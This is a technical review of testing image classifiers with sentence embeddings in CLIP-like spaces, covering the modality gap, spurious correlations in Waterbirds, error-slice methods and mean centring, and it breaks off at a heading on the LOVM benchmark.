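# Diagnosing image classifiers from text embeddings alone in joint vision-language spaces

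## How a sentence can be used to test an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Many classifiers now consist of two parts. A large pretrained network, the image encoder, turns the picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and a small trained layer, the classifier head, turns that vector into one score per class. If the encoder comes from a vision-language model such as CLIP, the model also has a text encoder, which turns sentences into vectors of the same length in the same space. A person can therefore give the head the vector for "a photo of a gull in a forest" instead of the vector for an actual photograph, and see which class scores highest. If the head scores the sentence roughly as it would score the photograph, people can look for the classifier's mistakes by writing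 sentences, before they collect any pictures. Researchers disagree about how closely the two sets of scores match, and much of the disagreement stems from how CLIP-like models arrange pictures and sentences in their shared space.

### One space for pictures and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They gathered 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together from scratch. Each training batch contains $N$ image-text pairs (32,768 for CLIP). The encoders turn these into $N$ image embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and $N$ text embeddings $y_1,\dots,y_N$, all scaled to length one. Of the $N \times N$ possible pairings, only $N$ pair an image with its own text. Training raises the cosine similarity of those pairs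 and lowers that of the others.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors, $\cos(u,v)$, equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, it equals the dot product, and the squared distance between them is $2(1-\cos(u,v))$, so more similar vectors are also closer together.

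The training objective, called a contrastive loss, has two halves. For the first half, take one image and treat all $N$ captions in the batch as answers to a multiple-choice question. Convert the similarities into probabilities, and penalise the model by the negative logarithm of the probability on the true caption. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write this as

$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

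The other half of the loss measures how well the model picks the right image for each caption, and the full loss is the average of the two halves. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Training adjusts it along with the model's other parameters, and in CLIP it ended at 1/100. At that setting, a caption whose cosine similarity to the image is only 0.05 higher than another's is about 150 times as probable.

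No term in this loss compares an image with another image or a caption with another caption. Subtracting the same constant from every $x_i \cdot y_j$ leaves every fraction unchanged, so only differences between similarities matter. A photograph has to lie closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, but the two can still be far apart.

### Zero-shot classifiers and trained heads

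There are two common ways to get a classifier out of such a model, and they use text very differently.

A zero-shot classifier needs no labelled images. For each class, Radford and colleagues encoded a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." and used the resulting text embedding as the vector for that class. The classifier assigns a new image to the class whose vector is most similar to the image's embedding. Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, their best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images.

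To train a head instead, the developer keeps the image encoder fixed, embeds labelled photographs, and fits a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class $c$. An image embedding $x$ then gets the score $w_c \cdot x + b_c$. When labels are available, a trained head is usually more accurate than a zero-shot classifier. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues compared, the zero-shot classifier scored 10 to 25 percentage points below a linear head trained on the full training set.

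Text-only diagnosis mostly concerns the trained head. Its weights are fitted without using any sentences, and they reflect whatever regularities the training photographs contain, including ones the developer never noticed. A text embedding is therefore a new kind of input for the head, whereas a zero-shot classifier is built from text.

### Waterbirds and error slices

The standard example of an unnoticed regularity is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on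 land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

The background here is an attribute, meaning a describable property of the image that should not decide its class. Its link to the class is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes a bird a waterbird. Training can favor this correlation because a rule that ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever the image contained water would be right on 95% of the training images. The same rule would misclassify every waterbird in a forest and every landbird at sea.

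Real training runs can end up close to that rule. With standard fine-tuning on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 97.3% average test accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background) was only 60.0%. When they stopped training early, the average was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%, about what a classifier would get from the background alone.

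Heads on CLIP embeddings have the same trouble. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, trained one on Waterbirds and measured its accuracy on real images from each group:

| Group | Share of its class in training | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 5% | 32.3% |
| Landbird on water | 5% | 65.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 95% | 95.5% |
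| Landbird on land | 95% | 99.8% |

The top two rows are error slices, which are groups of inputs that share attributes and on which the classifier errs far more often than average. This head's overall accuracy is about 97% when the four groups are weighted by how common they are in the training data, so the average obscures these errors.

The birds are a toy example, but the same problem occurs in medicine. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays that came to rely on the chest drain doctors insert as treatment. Those models often fail on patients without a drain, for whom a missed collapse could be life-threatening.

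### Finding error slices with images

The usual way to find an error slice is to look at errors. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) states the task formally: given a fixed classifier and a labelled validation set, find rules that pick out subsets on which the expected loss exceeds that of the whole population by more than some threshold, and which are coherent enough for a person to interpret. The training images won't do for this, because a deep network has typically fitted them almost perfectly. (The ResNet-50 with 60.0% worst-group test accuracy had 100% on the same group in training.)

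Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues proposed, is a good example of how this works in practice, partly because it already uses a joint embedding space. It has three steps:

1. Embed every labelled image with CLIP or a similar model.
2. Fit a mixture model that sorts the images into slices. Each slice has its own region of the embedding space, its own distribution of true labels and its own distribution of predicted labels. A slice might thus gather pictures that look alike, carry the label "landbird" and received the prediction "waterbird".
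3. Average the embeddings in the slice, subtract the average embedding of its most common class, and search a long list of phrases for the one whose text embedding has the largest dot product with what is left.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known answers, drawn from photographs, X-rays and brain recordings. It recovered the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points better than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the correct name of the slice first in 35 to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. It did less well on slices that came from a correlation, as in Waterbirds. For these slices, simply splitting the photographs by true and predicted class worked better than the mixture model.

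Domino uses text only to caption clusters of images that have already been formed, and the classifier under test never receives any text. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object to this in *CB-SLICE* because the description comes from a separate language model and may have little to do with why the classifier failed. Their alternative works for classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts and then use those to predict the class. They cluster the misclassified validation images by the concepts that the classifier got wrong.

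Other recent methods change the order of the steps. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes "slice-then-tag" methods like Domino from "tag-then-slice" methods, which label images with attributes first, then look for combinations with many errors. *GH-ESD* (2025), which deals with object detection and segmentation, first forms hypotheses about failures with help from a language model, then tests them statistically against the vision model's actual errors.

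How well this works depends heavily on the images. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a Domino-like pipeline at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, on a dog-breed classifier with 90% accuracy. They found one cluster with only 71% accuracy, which a language model described as low-resolution or blurry pictures with cluttered backgrounds. But that cluster held only 14 images, so the finding is based on about four mistakes, and 53% of the test images ended up in no cluster at all. On military vehicles filmed in Ukraine, the clusters largely matched the three videos the frames came from. The least accurate cluster, at 44%, was almost all low-quality footage, but its description didn't mention that.

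Better clustering could fix some of this, but it can't make up for images missing from the test set. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a Waterbirds test set of 1,000 images would contain about 12 waterbirds on land, and the head in the table would get about eight of them wrong, leaving few errors to cluster. If a combination of attributes never occurs in the test set, clustering can't find errors on it, however badly the classifier would do on it after deployment.

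Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a gender classifier. They trained it on face photographs resampled to match the population of Montana, so that 0.3% of the training faces were Black. When they ran Domino on images with the same mix, it returned slices of the majority group and none of the minorities. With images from outside that mix, it did find some of the right slices. Domino competes with their own method, but the definition of the task gives reason to expect this result. People who build image-based tools also acknowledge the problem. *HiBug2* describes errors beyond the validation set as often overlooked, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs could give practitioners a false sense of security.

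### Sentences in place of images, and the modality gap

Zhang and colleagues proposed testing classifiers with sentences instead of images. Someone who suspects that backgrounds affect the predictions can write sentences that combine many species with many backgrounds, encode them, feed the text embeddings to the trained head, and check whether it predicts the correct class for each species named. A sentence used in this way is called a text probe. Probes take almost no effort to produce, they can describe combinations that nobody has photographed, and a slice found with them already has a name. The method depends on cross-modal transfer, meaning that the head gives similar predictions for an image embedding $x$ and for the embedding $y$ of a matching sentence.

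An image classifier may not respond to a sentence as it would to a matching image, because CLIP and similar models place image and text embeddings in separate regions of the joint space. Liang and colleagues named this separation the modality gap and measured it as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. For CLIP, on 5,000 captioned photographs, that difference had a length of 0.82, in a space where every embedding has length one. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) describes the two regions as linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide all the images from all the texts. The gap persists in newer encoders. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that in both CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google, position along a single direction was enough to tell image from text without error.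 The cause is still disputed. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the random initialization of the two encoders and a loss that preserves the separation, while *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) cites experiments that suggest initialization is not the cause.

A zero-shot classifier can live with this, since it compares one image with several texts that all lie on the far side of the gap. A trained head has only ever received vectors from the image side. Write $g = x - y$ for the gap vector of one matching pair. The head's score for the sentence is then

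$$w_c \cdot y + b_c = (w_c \cdot x + b_c) - w_c \cdot g$$

That is the score the photograph would have got, minus a term that depends on the gap and on the class. If $w_c \cdot g$ is the same for every class, the ranking of the classes doesn't change and the sentence gets the same answer as the photograph. If it differs, the sentence may get a different answer for reasons unrelated to birds or backgrounds. For example, if the term favoured "landbird", even "a photo of a gull on the ocean" might be classified as a landbird, and the tester would report a failure that no photograph would show. The term can also cancel a real failure, so that the tester misses it.

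There are three views on how to use text given the gap between image and text embeddings. Zhang and colleagues defend the most optimistic view, that the gap has a harmless shape and text can replace test images. The opposing view is that text is a poor substitute, because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph contains and its embedding differs from the photograph's in ways that no single correction removes. The third view is that text can be used to interpret the classifier's weights. The weight vectors of a linear head lie in the same space as text embeddings, so comparing them shows which describable attributes raise or lower a class's score. This does not require assuming that a sentence will get the same prediction as a photograph.

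## The view that sentences can replace test images

To support using sentences in place of test images, Zhang and colleagues first argue mathematically that training a linear head on photographs should make it insensitive to the modality gap. They then give captions to heads trained only on photographs and compare the predictions with those for photographs.

Both steps need an exact definition of cross-modal transfer. Draw a matching image and text at random, and call their embeddings $x$ and $y$. A head $h$ achieves cross-modal transfer if

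$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[D(h(x),h(y))\big] \approx 0$$

where $D$ measures how far two predictions differ. The simplest choice for $D$ is 1 if the predicted classes differ and 0 if they agree. The left side is then the share of pairs for which the photograph and the caption get different answers.

This definition doesn't use the true class. A head that mistakes a gull in a forest for a landbird can still transfer perfectly if it makes the same mistake on the sentence, which is what a tester needs. The problem for testers is that the definition averages over all pairs. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so a head could treat the photograph and the sentence differently for every one of them and the average would barely change.

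### How a head can ignore the gap

Suppose the joint space had only three coordinates. The first is positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, and the second is positive for water backgrounds and negative for land. The third is the gap: it equals 0.4 for every photograph and −0.4 for every sentence. The head has weights (1, 1.5, 0) and answers "waterbird" when the score is above zero. A waterbird in a forest has the content (0.5, −0.5), so its photograph scores

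$$1 \times 0.5 + 1.5 \times (-0.5) + 0 \times 0.4 = -0.25$$

and the head misreads it as a landbird. The matching sentence has −0.4 in the third coordinate, but the head multiplies that by zero, so the sentence also scores −0.25 and exposes the same mistake. All four combinations work this way:

| Scene | Bird type | Background | Score, photograph or sentence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Waterbird |
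| Waterbird in a forest | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Landbird (wrong) |
| Landbird on water | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Waterbird (wrong) |
| Landbird in a forest | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 | Landbird |

The agreement between the photograph and the sentence depends on the third weight being zero. If it were 1, the head would classify the photograph of the waterbird in the forest correctly, with a score of 0.15, but would still classify the sentence as a landbird, with a score of −0.65.

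There is reason to expect a zero or near-zero weight on the third coordinate, because every training photograph has the same value there, 0.4. The coordinate therefore can't help the head tell a waterbird from a landbird, and any weight on it would only raise or lower all the scores together.

### The theorem and its proof

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call Proposition A.1. It has five assumptions:

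1. Every matching pair has the same gap vector, so $x - y = g$ for all pairs.
2. The gap is orthogonal to (at right angles to) the directions in which image embeddings vary. In symbols, $g \cdot x$ has the same value for every image.
3. Once the component along $g$ is removed, the image embeddings average to zero.
4. The head is linear and has no offset. It computes $Wu$ for an embedding $u$, where the matrix $W$ has one row of weights per class.
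5. Training finds the $W$ that minimises a squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\,\|Wx - \tilde e_c\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|_F^2, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

Here $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The target $\tilde e_c$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, minus the vector of class frequencies, so the targets average to zero over the training set. The conclusion is that $Wx = Wy$ for every matching pair, so the photograph and the sentence get identical scores.

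The proof splits each image embedding into two parts. By the second assumption, $x = x_\perp + \tau g$, where $x_\perp$ is orthogonal to $g$ and the number $\tau$ is the same for all images. Putting this into the squared error and expanding gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|Wx - \tilde e_c\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|Wx_\perp - \tilde e_c\|^2 + 2\tau\,(Wg)\cdot\mathbb{E}[Wx_\perp - \tilde e_c] + \tau^2\|Wg\|^2$$

The middle term is zero, because $x_\perp$ and $\tilde e_c$ both average to zero. The first term depends only on how $W$ treats directions orthogonal to $g$. The penalty splits along the same line: one part concerns those orthogonal directions, and the other equals $\lambda\|Wg\|^2/\|g\|^2$. So $Wg$ enters the whole objective only through

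$$\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\lambda}{\|g\|^2}\right)\|Wg\|^2$$

No other term in the objective conflicts with this one, which is smallest when $Wg = 0$. The two scores are then equal, because $Wx - Wy = W(x-y) = Wg$. In the toy example, $Wg = 0$ corresponds to the zero in the third place of the head.

The third assumption, that the remaining parts of the image embeddings average to zero, matters because the middle term would otherwise survive, and the head could lower its error by using the constant gap coordinate as an offset. Sentences have a different constant there, so they would get the wrong offset. A head with a separate, unpenalized offset does not need to use the gap coordinate this way, and the penalty on $W$ still pushes $Wg$ to zero. Without a penalty on $W$, many values of $Wg$ fit the photographs equally well because the offset can compensate for each of them, so training will not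 necessarily bring $Wg$ to zero.

Ordinary practice departs from the theorem in other ways too. *CUBIC* (Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues, 2025), a later method for finding biases with text, relies on the transfer result and leaves out the offset as the theorem requires. But it trains its heads with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which the theorem does not cover. The proof is best read as an explanation of why transfer is possible, and whether a particular head transfers still has to be measured.

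Zhang and colleagues give a second argument that does not need a constant gap. For a simplified contrastive loss, and a space with unlimited dimensions, perfect training makes the dot product $x_i \cdot y_j$ equal to the probability $p_{ij}$ that image $i$ and text $j$ occur together as a pair. Now build a head by adding up the image embeddings in each class. Its score for text $j$ and class $c$ is

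$$\sum_{i \in c} x_i \cdot y_j = \sum_{i \in c} p_{ij}$$

which is the probability that text $j$ occurs with an image of class $c$. If a caption occurs only with pictures of waterbirds, its score for every other class is zero. The size and shape of the gap never come into it, because the score is made only of image-text dot products, and those are what contrastive training controls. This argument has its own idealisations. CLIP's loss is similar but not the same, its smaller models have 512 dimensions, and developers don't usually build heads by adding up embeddings. They do start out that way, in a sense: one step of gradient descent from zero weights gives roughly this head.

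### Why the gap might be constant

The theorem assumes a constant, orthogonal gap. In *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, a follow-up from the same Stanford group, Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024) try to explain where the gap comes from.

In an untrained CLIP model with a 512-dimensional embedding space, 25 dimensions accounted for 99% of the variation among embeddings of photographs, and 230 did so for embeddings of captions. Even if those two sets of dimensions don't overlap at all, that leaves 257 in which neither kind of embedding varies noticeably. Image and text embeddings each have a constant value there, and the values differ because the two encoders start from different random weights, so the gap exists before training starts.

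Training does not close the gap between image and text embeddings. The contrastive loss moves an image embedding $x_i$ in the direction of a weighted sum of differences between text embeddings, $y_j - y_i$. If all the texts have the same value in some dimension, those differences are zero there, so the image embedding doesn't move along that dimension. Likewise, text embeddings don't move along a dimension in which all the images have the same value. In a simulation with 1,000 artificial pairs, 200,000 training steps aligned the dimensions in which embeddings varied, but the gap in the constant dimensions only shrank from 0.99 to 0.82.

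On this account, a matching image-caption pair satisfies $x - y = c_\perp + \epsilon$, where $c_\perp$ is constant and orthogonal to the content, and $\epsilon$ is random noise that differs from pair to pair. The original theorem has no $\epsilon$. The noise arises because the loss is close to zero once each image is clearly closer to its own caption than to the others, so training stops before the pair lines up exactly. A linear head $W$ therefore gives an image and its caption scores that differ by $W\epsilon$ even if $Wc_\perp$ is zero. How much that matters depends on the size of the noise and whether it is random.

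### Mean centring

A tester who doubts that a head ignores the gap can try to remove it. Zhang and colleagues do this by mean centring. They compute the average image embedding $\bar x$ and train the head on $x - \bar x$ instead of $x$. When they test the head with text, they compute the average text embedding $\bar y$ and feed in $y - \bar y$. For a matching pair, the difference between the two inputs is now

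$$(x - \bar x) - (y - \bar y) = (x - y) - (\bar x - \bar y)$$

Subtracting the average gap would put a photograph and its caption at the same point if every pair had the same gap. Otherwise, the two still differ by the residual, which is the pair's gap minus the average gap.

Estimating the averages doesn't require matching pairs. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 5,000 unpaired samples were enough for a stable estimate in *TextME*, which extends the idea to sound, molecules and other kinds of data. An existing classifier head doesn't need retraining. Subtracting $\bar x$ from every image embedding changes each class score by a fixed amount, which an offset can absorb, so adding $\bar x - \bar y$ to each text embedding has the same effect as centring both the image and text embeddings.

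The two averages should differ only in the gap, so the texts and the images must cover roughly the same mix of scenes. In the three-coordinate space, suppose that three quarters of the photographs show landbirds in forests and the rest show waterbirds on water. Their average content is (−0.25, −0.25). If the tester computes $\bar y$ from probes that cover all four combinations of bird and background equally, the average content of the texts is (0, 0). Adding $\bar x - \bar y$ then closes the gap, but it also shifts every sentence towards "landbird" and "forest", which lowers its score by 0.625. The sentence about a landbird on water scores −0.375 instead of 0.25, and the tester misses a real failure. Captions of ordinary training images would be a safer source for $\bar y$ than the probes.

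Centring also tends to help zero-shot classifiers. Sharma and Saxena measured an average gain of 2.5 percentage points across 15 combinations of encoder and dataset.

### From a list of attributes to a list of weak spots

If text embeddings do stand in for image embeddings, the diagnosis itself is simple. Zhang and colleagues call their method DrML, and it works as follows for Waterbirds:

1. List the attributes that might matter. Here these are the species of bird (200 values) and the place (ocean, natural lake, broadleaf forest or bamboo forest).
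2. Form every combination, which gives 800.
3. Turn each combination into a sentence with a template such as "a photo of a {species} in the {place}."
4. Reword each sentence with the 80 templates that Radford and colleagues wrote for CLIP, which include "a blurry photo of", "a close-up photo of" and "a sketch of". There are now 64,000 sentences.
5. Encode the sentences, feed them to the head, and record the probability it gives to the correct class, which follows from the species. Average these probabilities over all the wordings of the same combination.
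6. Sort the combinations from the lowest average to the highest, and merge similar ones into larger slices, such as all waterbirds on land.

A tester could count correct answers instead of averaging probabilities, but with a single sentence per combination the count is either 0 or 1, while the probability also shows how close the head came to the correct answer. Averaging the results over the 80 wordings dampens quirks in each sentence's embedding that have nothing to do with the scene.

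Zhang and colleagues used the same method on two other datasets. They tested 126 combinations of race, age and gender for FairFace, a collection of face photographs, and 36 combinations of size, colour and shape for a synthetic set of coloured triangles and squares. On Waterbirds, the top-ranked slices were waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the two weaknesses the dataset was designed to produce.

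An alternative is to generate an image from each sentence with a text-to-image model and test the classifier on those images. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a 2022 model and estimated that it took thousands of times more computation. The images were also unreliable. For example, the prompt for a red square produced an image of Red Square in Moscow. Image generators have improved a great deal since then, so the extra computation is now the more lasting objection.

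The method can only find failures that involve the listed attributes. Zhang and colleagues accept this and compare it to software testing, where somebody also has to decide which cases to try. They say that weather, traffic and pedestrians are easy to think of for a self-driving car, and that a tester can extend the list as results come in or ask a language model for descriptions. Their own experiments used attributes recorded by the makers of each dataset rather than hand-picked ones, but the planted flaws were still always on the list. The experiments therefore test whether the method recognises a weakness once somebody has named it. They do not measure how often a tester would think to name it.

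### Measuring the influence of "ocean"

A list of weak slices shows where a head fails. To find out which attribute is responsible, Zhang and colleagues compute how much each one changes the predictions. They use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. If there are $n$ attributes in all, the influence of attribute $a$ on class $c$ is

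$$s_c(a) = \sum_{F \not\ni a} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{k}}\,\Big[p_c(F \text{ with } a) - p_c(F)\Big]$$

The sum runs over every set $F$ of attributes that leaves out $a$, including the empty set, and $k$ is the number of attributes in $F$. The term $p_c(F)$ is the average probability that the head gives to class $c$ for inputs with the attributes in $F$, so the square bracket is the change in that probability from adding $a$. The fraction weights this change by the probability that exactly the attributes in $F$ come before $a$ in a random ordering of all the attributes.

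Take just two attributes, "gull" and "ocean". "Ocean" comes first in half of the orderings and second in the other half, so its influence on "waterbird" is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(\text{ocean}) - p(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(\text{gull, ocean}) - p(\text{gull})\big]$$

As an invented example, suppose the head gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.4 for "a photo of a bird" and 0.8 for "a photo of a bird on the ocean". For a gull, the probabilities are 0.7 without the ocean and 0.9 with it. The influence of "ocean" is the average of the two increases, 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0.3.

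With 200 species and four places, the full sum would have an astronomical number of terms, most of them meaningless, since no bird is both a gull and a crow. A much shorter, practical version is to write "a photo of a {species}" and "a photo of a {species} on the ocean" for many species, and average the difference in the probability of "waterbird".

For the actual Waterbirds head, "ocean" had an influence of 0.31 on the class "waterbird", natural lakes 0.07, broadleaf forest −0.15 and bamboo forest −0.19. The place shouldn't affect the classification, so these influences are direct evidence of the flaw. The dataset groups oceans and lakes together as water, but the ocean had about four times as much influence as the lake. On FairFace, none of the reported ages changed the probability of "female" by more than about 0.02, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the head had learned no obvious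 spurious correlation between age and gender.

The coloured shapes are a more awkward case for this view. The head had trained only on orange triangles and green squares. As expected, "orange" raised the probability of "triangle" by 0.37 and "green" lowered it by 0.33. "Pink", a colour absent from the training images, lowered it by 0.12, and Zhang and colleagues present this as a bias they discovered through language. Yet the head correctly classified 98.6% of the actual images of pink triangles. The influence score measures how the head responds to a word, so any conclusion about images depends on that response transferring to them.

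Méndez and colleagues later tested the influence score on a harder task. They trained heads on subsets of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in which the class correlated with another attribute, such as hair colour, to varying degrees. They used real images to find which attribute biased each head most, then checked whether the score ranked it first. The score ranked that attribute first in 27% of cases and in the top five in 67%, compared with roughly 5% and 25% for guessing among about 20 candidates. Their own score, which compares the head's weights with the direction in which a word moves a text embedding, did slightly better, at 31% and 73%. Both scores were always right on Waterbirds, where there were only two candidate backgrounds.

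### Heads trained on photographs, tested on captions

The most direct evidence for the optimistic view comes from heads that Zhang and colleagues trained on photographs and tested on text. They used 118,000 training images and 5,000 test images from MS-COCO, a set of everyday scenes in which people have marked 80 kinds of object and written captions. Each image was paired with one caption picked at random from its five. Given an image or a caption, the head predicted which of the 80 kinds of object were present.

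Performance on such a task is usually given as an F1 score, which combines two things: how many of the head's "yes" answers are right, and how many of the objects that are present it finds. Macro F1 is the average over the 80 kinds of object, with rare ones counting as much as common ones. The table compares a random head, a linear head and a small neural network with one hidden layer:

| Head | Macro F1 on photographs | Macro F1 on captions | Macro F1 on captions, mean-centred |
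|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 4.4 | 4.4 | – |
| Linear | 67.9 | 54.3 | 61.7 |
| Small network | 71.6 | 61.4 | 63.6 |

The linear head kept four fifths of its score on text embeddings, even though it had never received one before. Centring lowered its score on photographs only from 67.9 to 67.8. The small network transferred better than the linear head without any correction, even though the theorem doesn't cover networks.

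These results also show how far real embeddings are from the theorem's assumptions. If the assumptions held exactly, captions would score as well as photographs, and centring would change nothing, because a head with $Wg = 0$ already ignores the gap. Centring raised the linear head's score by 7.4 points, a little over half of the 13.6 points lost, so the head's weights must have been partly aligned with the gap. One possible cause of the remaining loss is that people who write captions leave things out, and a head can't detect a spoon that the caption doesn't mention. This would not count against the theory. Another possible cause is the residual, which centring doesn't remove.

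Zhang and colleagues also report that the linear head gave the same answer for the photograph and the caption 96.4% of the time. That figure is inflated because a typical picture contains only a few of the 80 objects, so most answers are "no" for both, and a head that always output "no" would agree 100% of the time. Even the head with random weights reached 86.4%, presumably because it gives much the same answers to any input. The disagreement rate is more informative. It fell from 13.6% with random weights to 3.6% for the trained head and 1.6% after centring. A rate of 3.6% is about three of the 80 answers per picture, which is sizeable compared with the few objects a picture contains.

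The second test used ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear head on 40,000 photographs and tested it on 10,000 others, of which it classified 70.9% correctly. They also put each class name into the 80 templates. The same head classified 85.2% of those sentences correctly, and 87.5% with mean centring.

This accuracy is strong evidence that the gap does not substantially reorder the classes. Random guessing would be right one time in 1,000. If the gap had added very different amounts to the 1,000 class scores, the same few classes would have scored highest for nearly every image, and accuracy would have been very low.

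A head trained on photographs does better on sentences because every test sentence contains the name of the correct class and little else. A photograph of a guitar may show half of it, behind a chair, in bad light, next to three other things that also have ImageNet classes. The word "guitar" is as legible in "A blurry photo of a guitar" as in any other sentence. The 80 sentences for one class are also far more alike than 80 photographs would be. A linear head trained on the sentences classified 99.7% of other sentences correctly but only 49.5% of photographs, which shows how little variety the sentences contain.

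A tester therefore can't use accuracy on sentences to predict accuracy on photographs, which was 14 points lower here. The method can still be defended because it only needs to rank slices from worst to best, so it would still work if sentences were easier than photographs by about the same amount in every slice. The ImageNet test can't show whether they are, because it gives only an average over all classes.

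### Later work on the same premise

Several groups have since built on cross-modal transfer, mostly to train models on text and then use them on other kinds of data. Like diagnosis, this assumes that text embeddings can stand in for embeddings of other data, but it relies on that assumption more heavily.

Kim, Bae and Kim (2025) come closest to the original setting in *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation*. They trained linear heads on CLIP image embeddings, then continued training on text embeddings of class descriptions written by a language model, which covered features such as a frog's colour and skin. A scoring rule selected the ten most helpful descriptions for each class. Accuracy on photographs rose on all nine datasets, from 71.3% to 75.1% on a set of 200 bird species, and by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard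 sets of small images. Training on text can therefore change a head's weights in ways that improve its accuracy on photographs, but it doesn't always do so. On CIFAR-10, the descriptions from all four rival methods lowered accuracy by nearly a point.

*TLDR* (Park, Jeong and Moon, 2023) uses text to retrain the last layer of a classifier other than CLIP. To do this, it maps CLIP's space into that classifier's feature space and constrains the map to satisfy the condition from the proof, $Wg = 0$.

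Hong and colleagues went furthest beyond photographs, using existing encoders for images, video, sound, 3D shapes, X-rays and molecules, each with a matching text encoder. For each one, they trained a small network on mean-centred text embeddings only, then fed it mean-centred embeddings of the non-text data. On average, the result kept 74.5% of the original encoders' performance, with 89.2% for classification and 65.3% for retrieval. Small displacements matter more in retrieval, which means finding the one item that matches a description, than in picking a broad class. The classification result is encouraging for text probes, which involve only classification.

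Centring was often essential. On one benchmark of 3D shapes, accuracy was 4.1% without it and 70.9% with it. For molecules, centring made results slightly worse (36.4 without, 34.8 with), and the molecule encoder was the only one whose gap clearly varied in direction from sample to sample. Hong and colleagues therefore advise checking how consistent the gap is before relying on the correction. Accuracy on the 3D-shape benchmark also dropped to 12.1% when they trained on general English sentences instead of descriptions of 3D shapes.

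The case for replacing images with text is weaker for tasks that need more detail than a class label. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* describes a captioning model trained on text embeddings alone and then given photographs. On CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, the model scored 13.0 with no correction and 25.2 with mean centring. Adding random noise to the text embeddings during training, without centring, raised the score to 87.6, and combining the two raised it to 93.3. Training with noise makes the model tolerate inputs that are slightly off. Noise helped much more than centring, which suggests that, for this task, variation in the gap between image and text embeddings from pair to pair was a bigger obstacle than the average gap.

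For a harder task, Mishra, Sternig and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding in the Dark*, trained a language model on sequences of up to 100 text embeddings, each describing one moment of an imagined video, and asked it when a given event starts and ends. The score measures the overlap between the predicted and true intervals, with 100 for a perfect match. The model scored 61.5 on text, but when frames from real videos replaced the sentences, it scored 5.0 on one benchmark and 11.1 on another. Some of that drop must come from the change from invented to real videos. With a CLIP encoder, centring combined with noise scored 5.1 on the first benchmark, below the 7.0 scored with no correction. Replacing each frame with an average of the text embeddings nearest to it worked better, scoring 14.5 and 20.7 on the two benchmarks, still far below the score on text.

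## The view that text is a poor substitute for images

Researchers have also tried to replace test images with text when choosing between vision-language models, and the results were poor. Someone might have a list of classes but no labelled photographs, and want to know which of several dozen CLIP-like models would classify photographs of those classes best. If text embeddings can stand in for image embeddings, a language model could write captions for each class, and the CLIP-like model that classifies the captions best should also classify the photographs best. Several groups have compared such predictions with accuracies on real images, and their results are the main evidence for the view that text is a poor substitute. However, choosing a model differs from testing a single classifier in ways that weaken this evidence.

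### The LOVM benchmark

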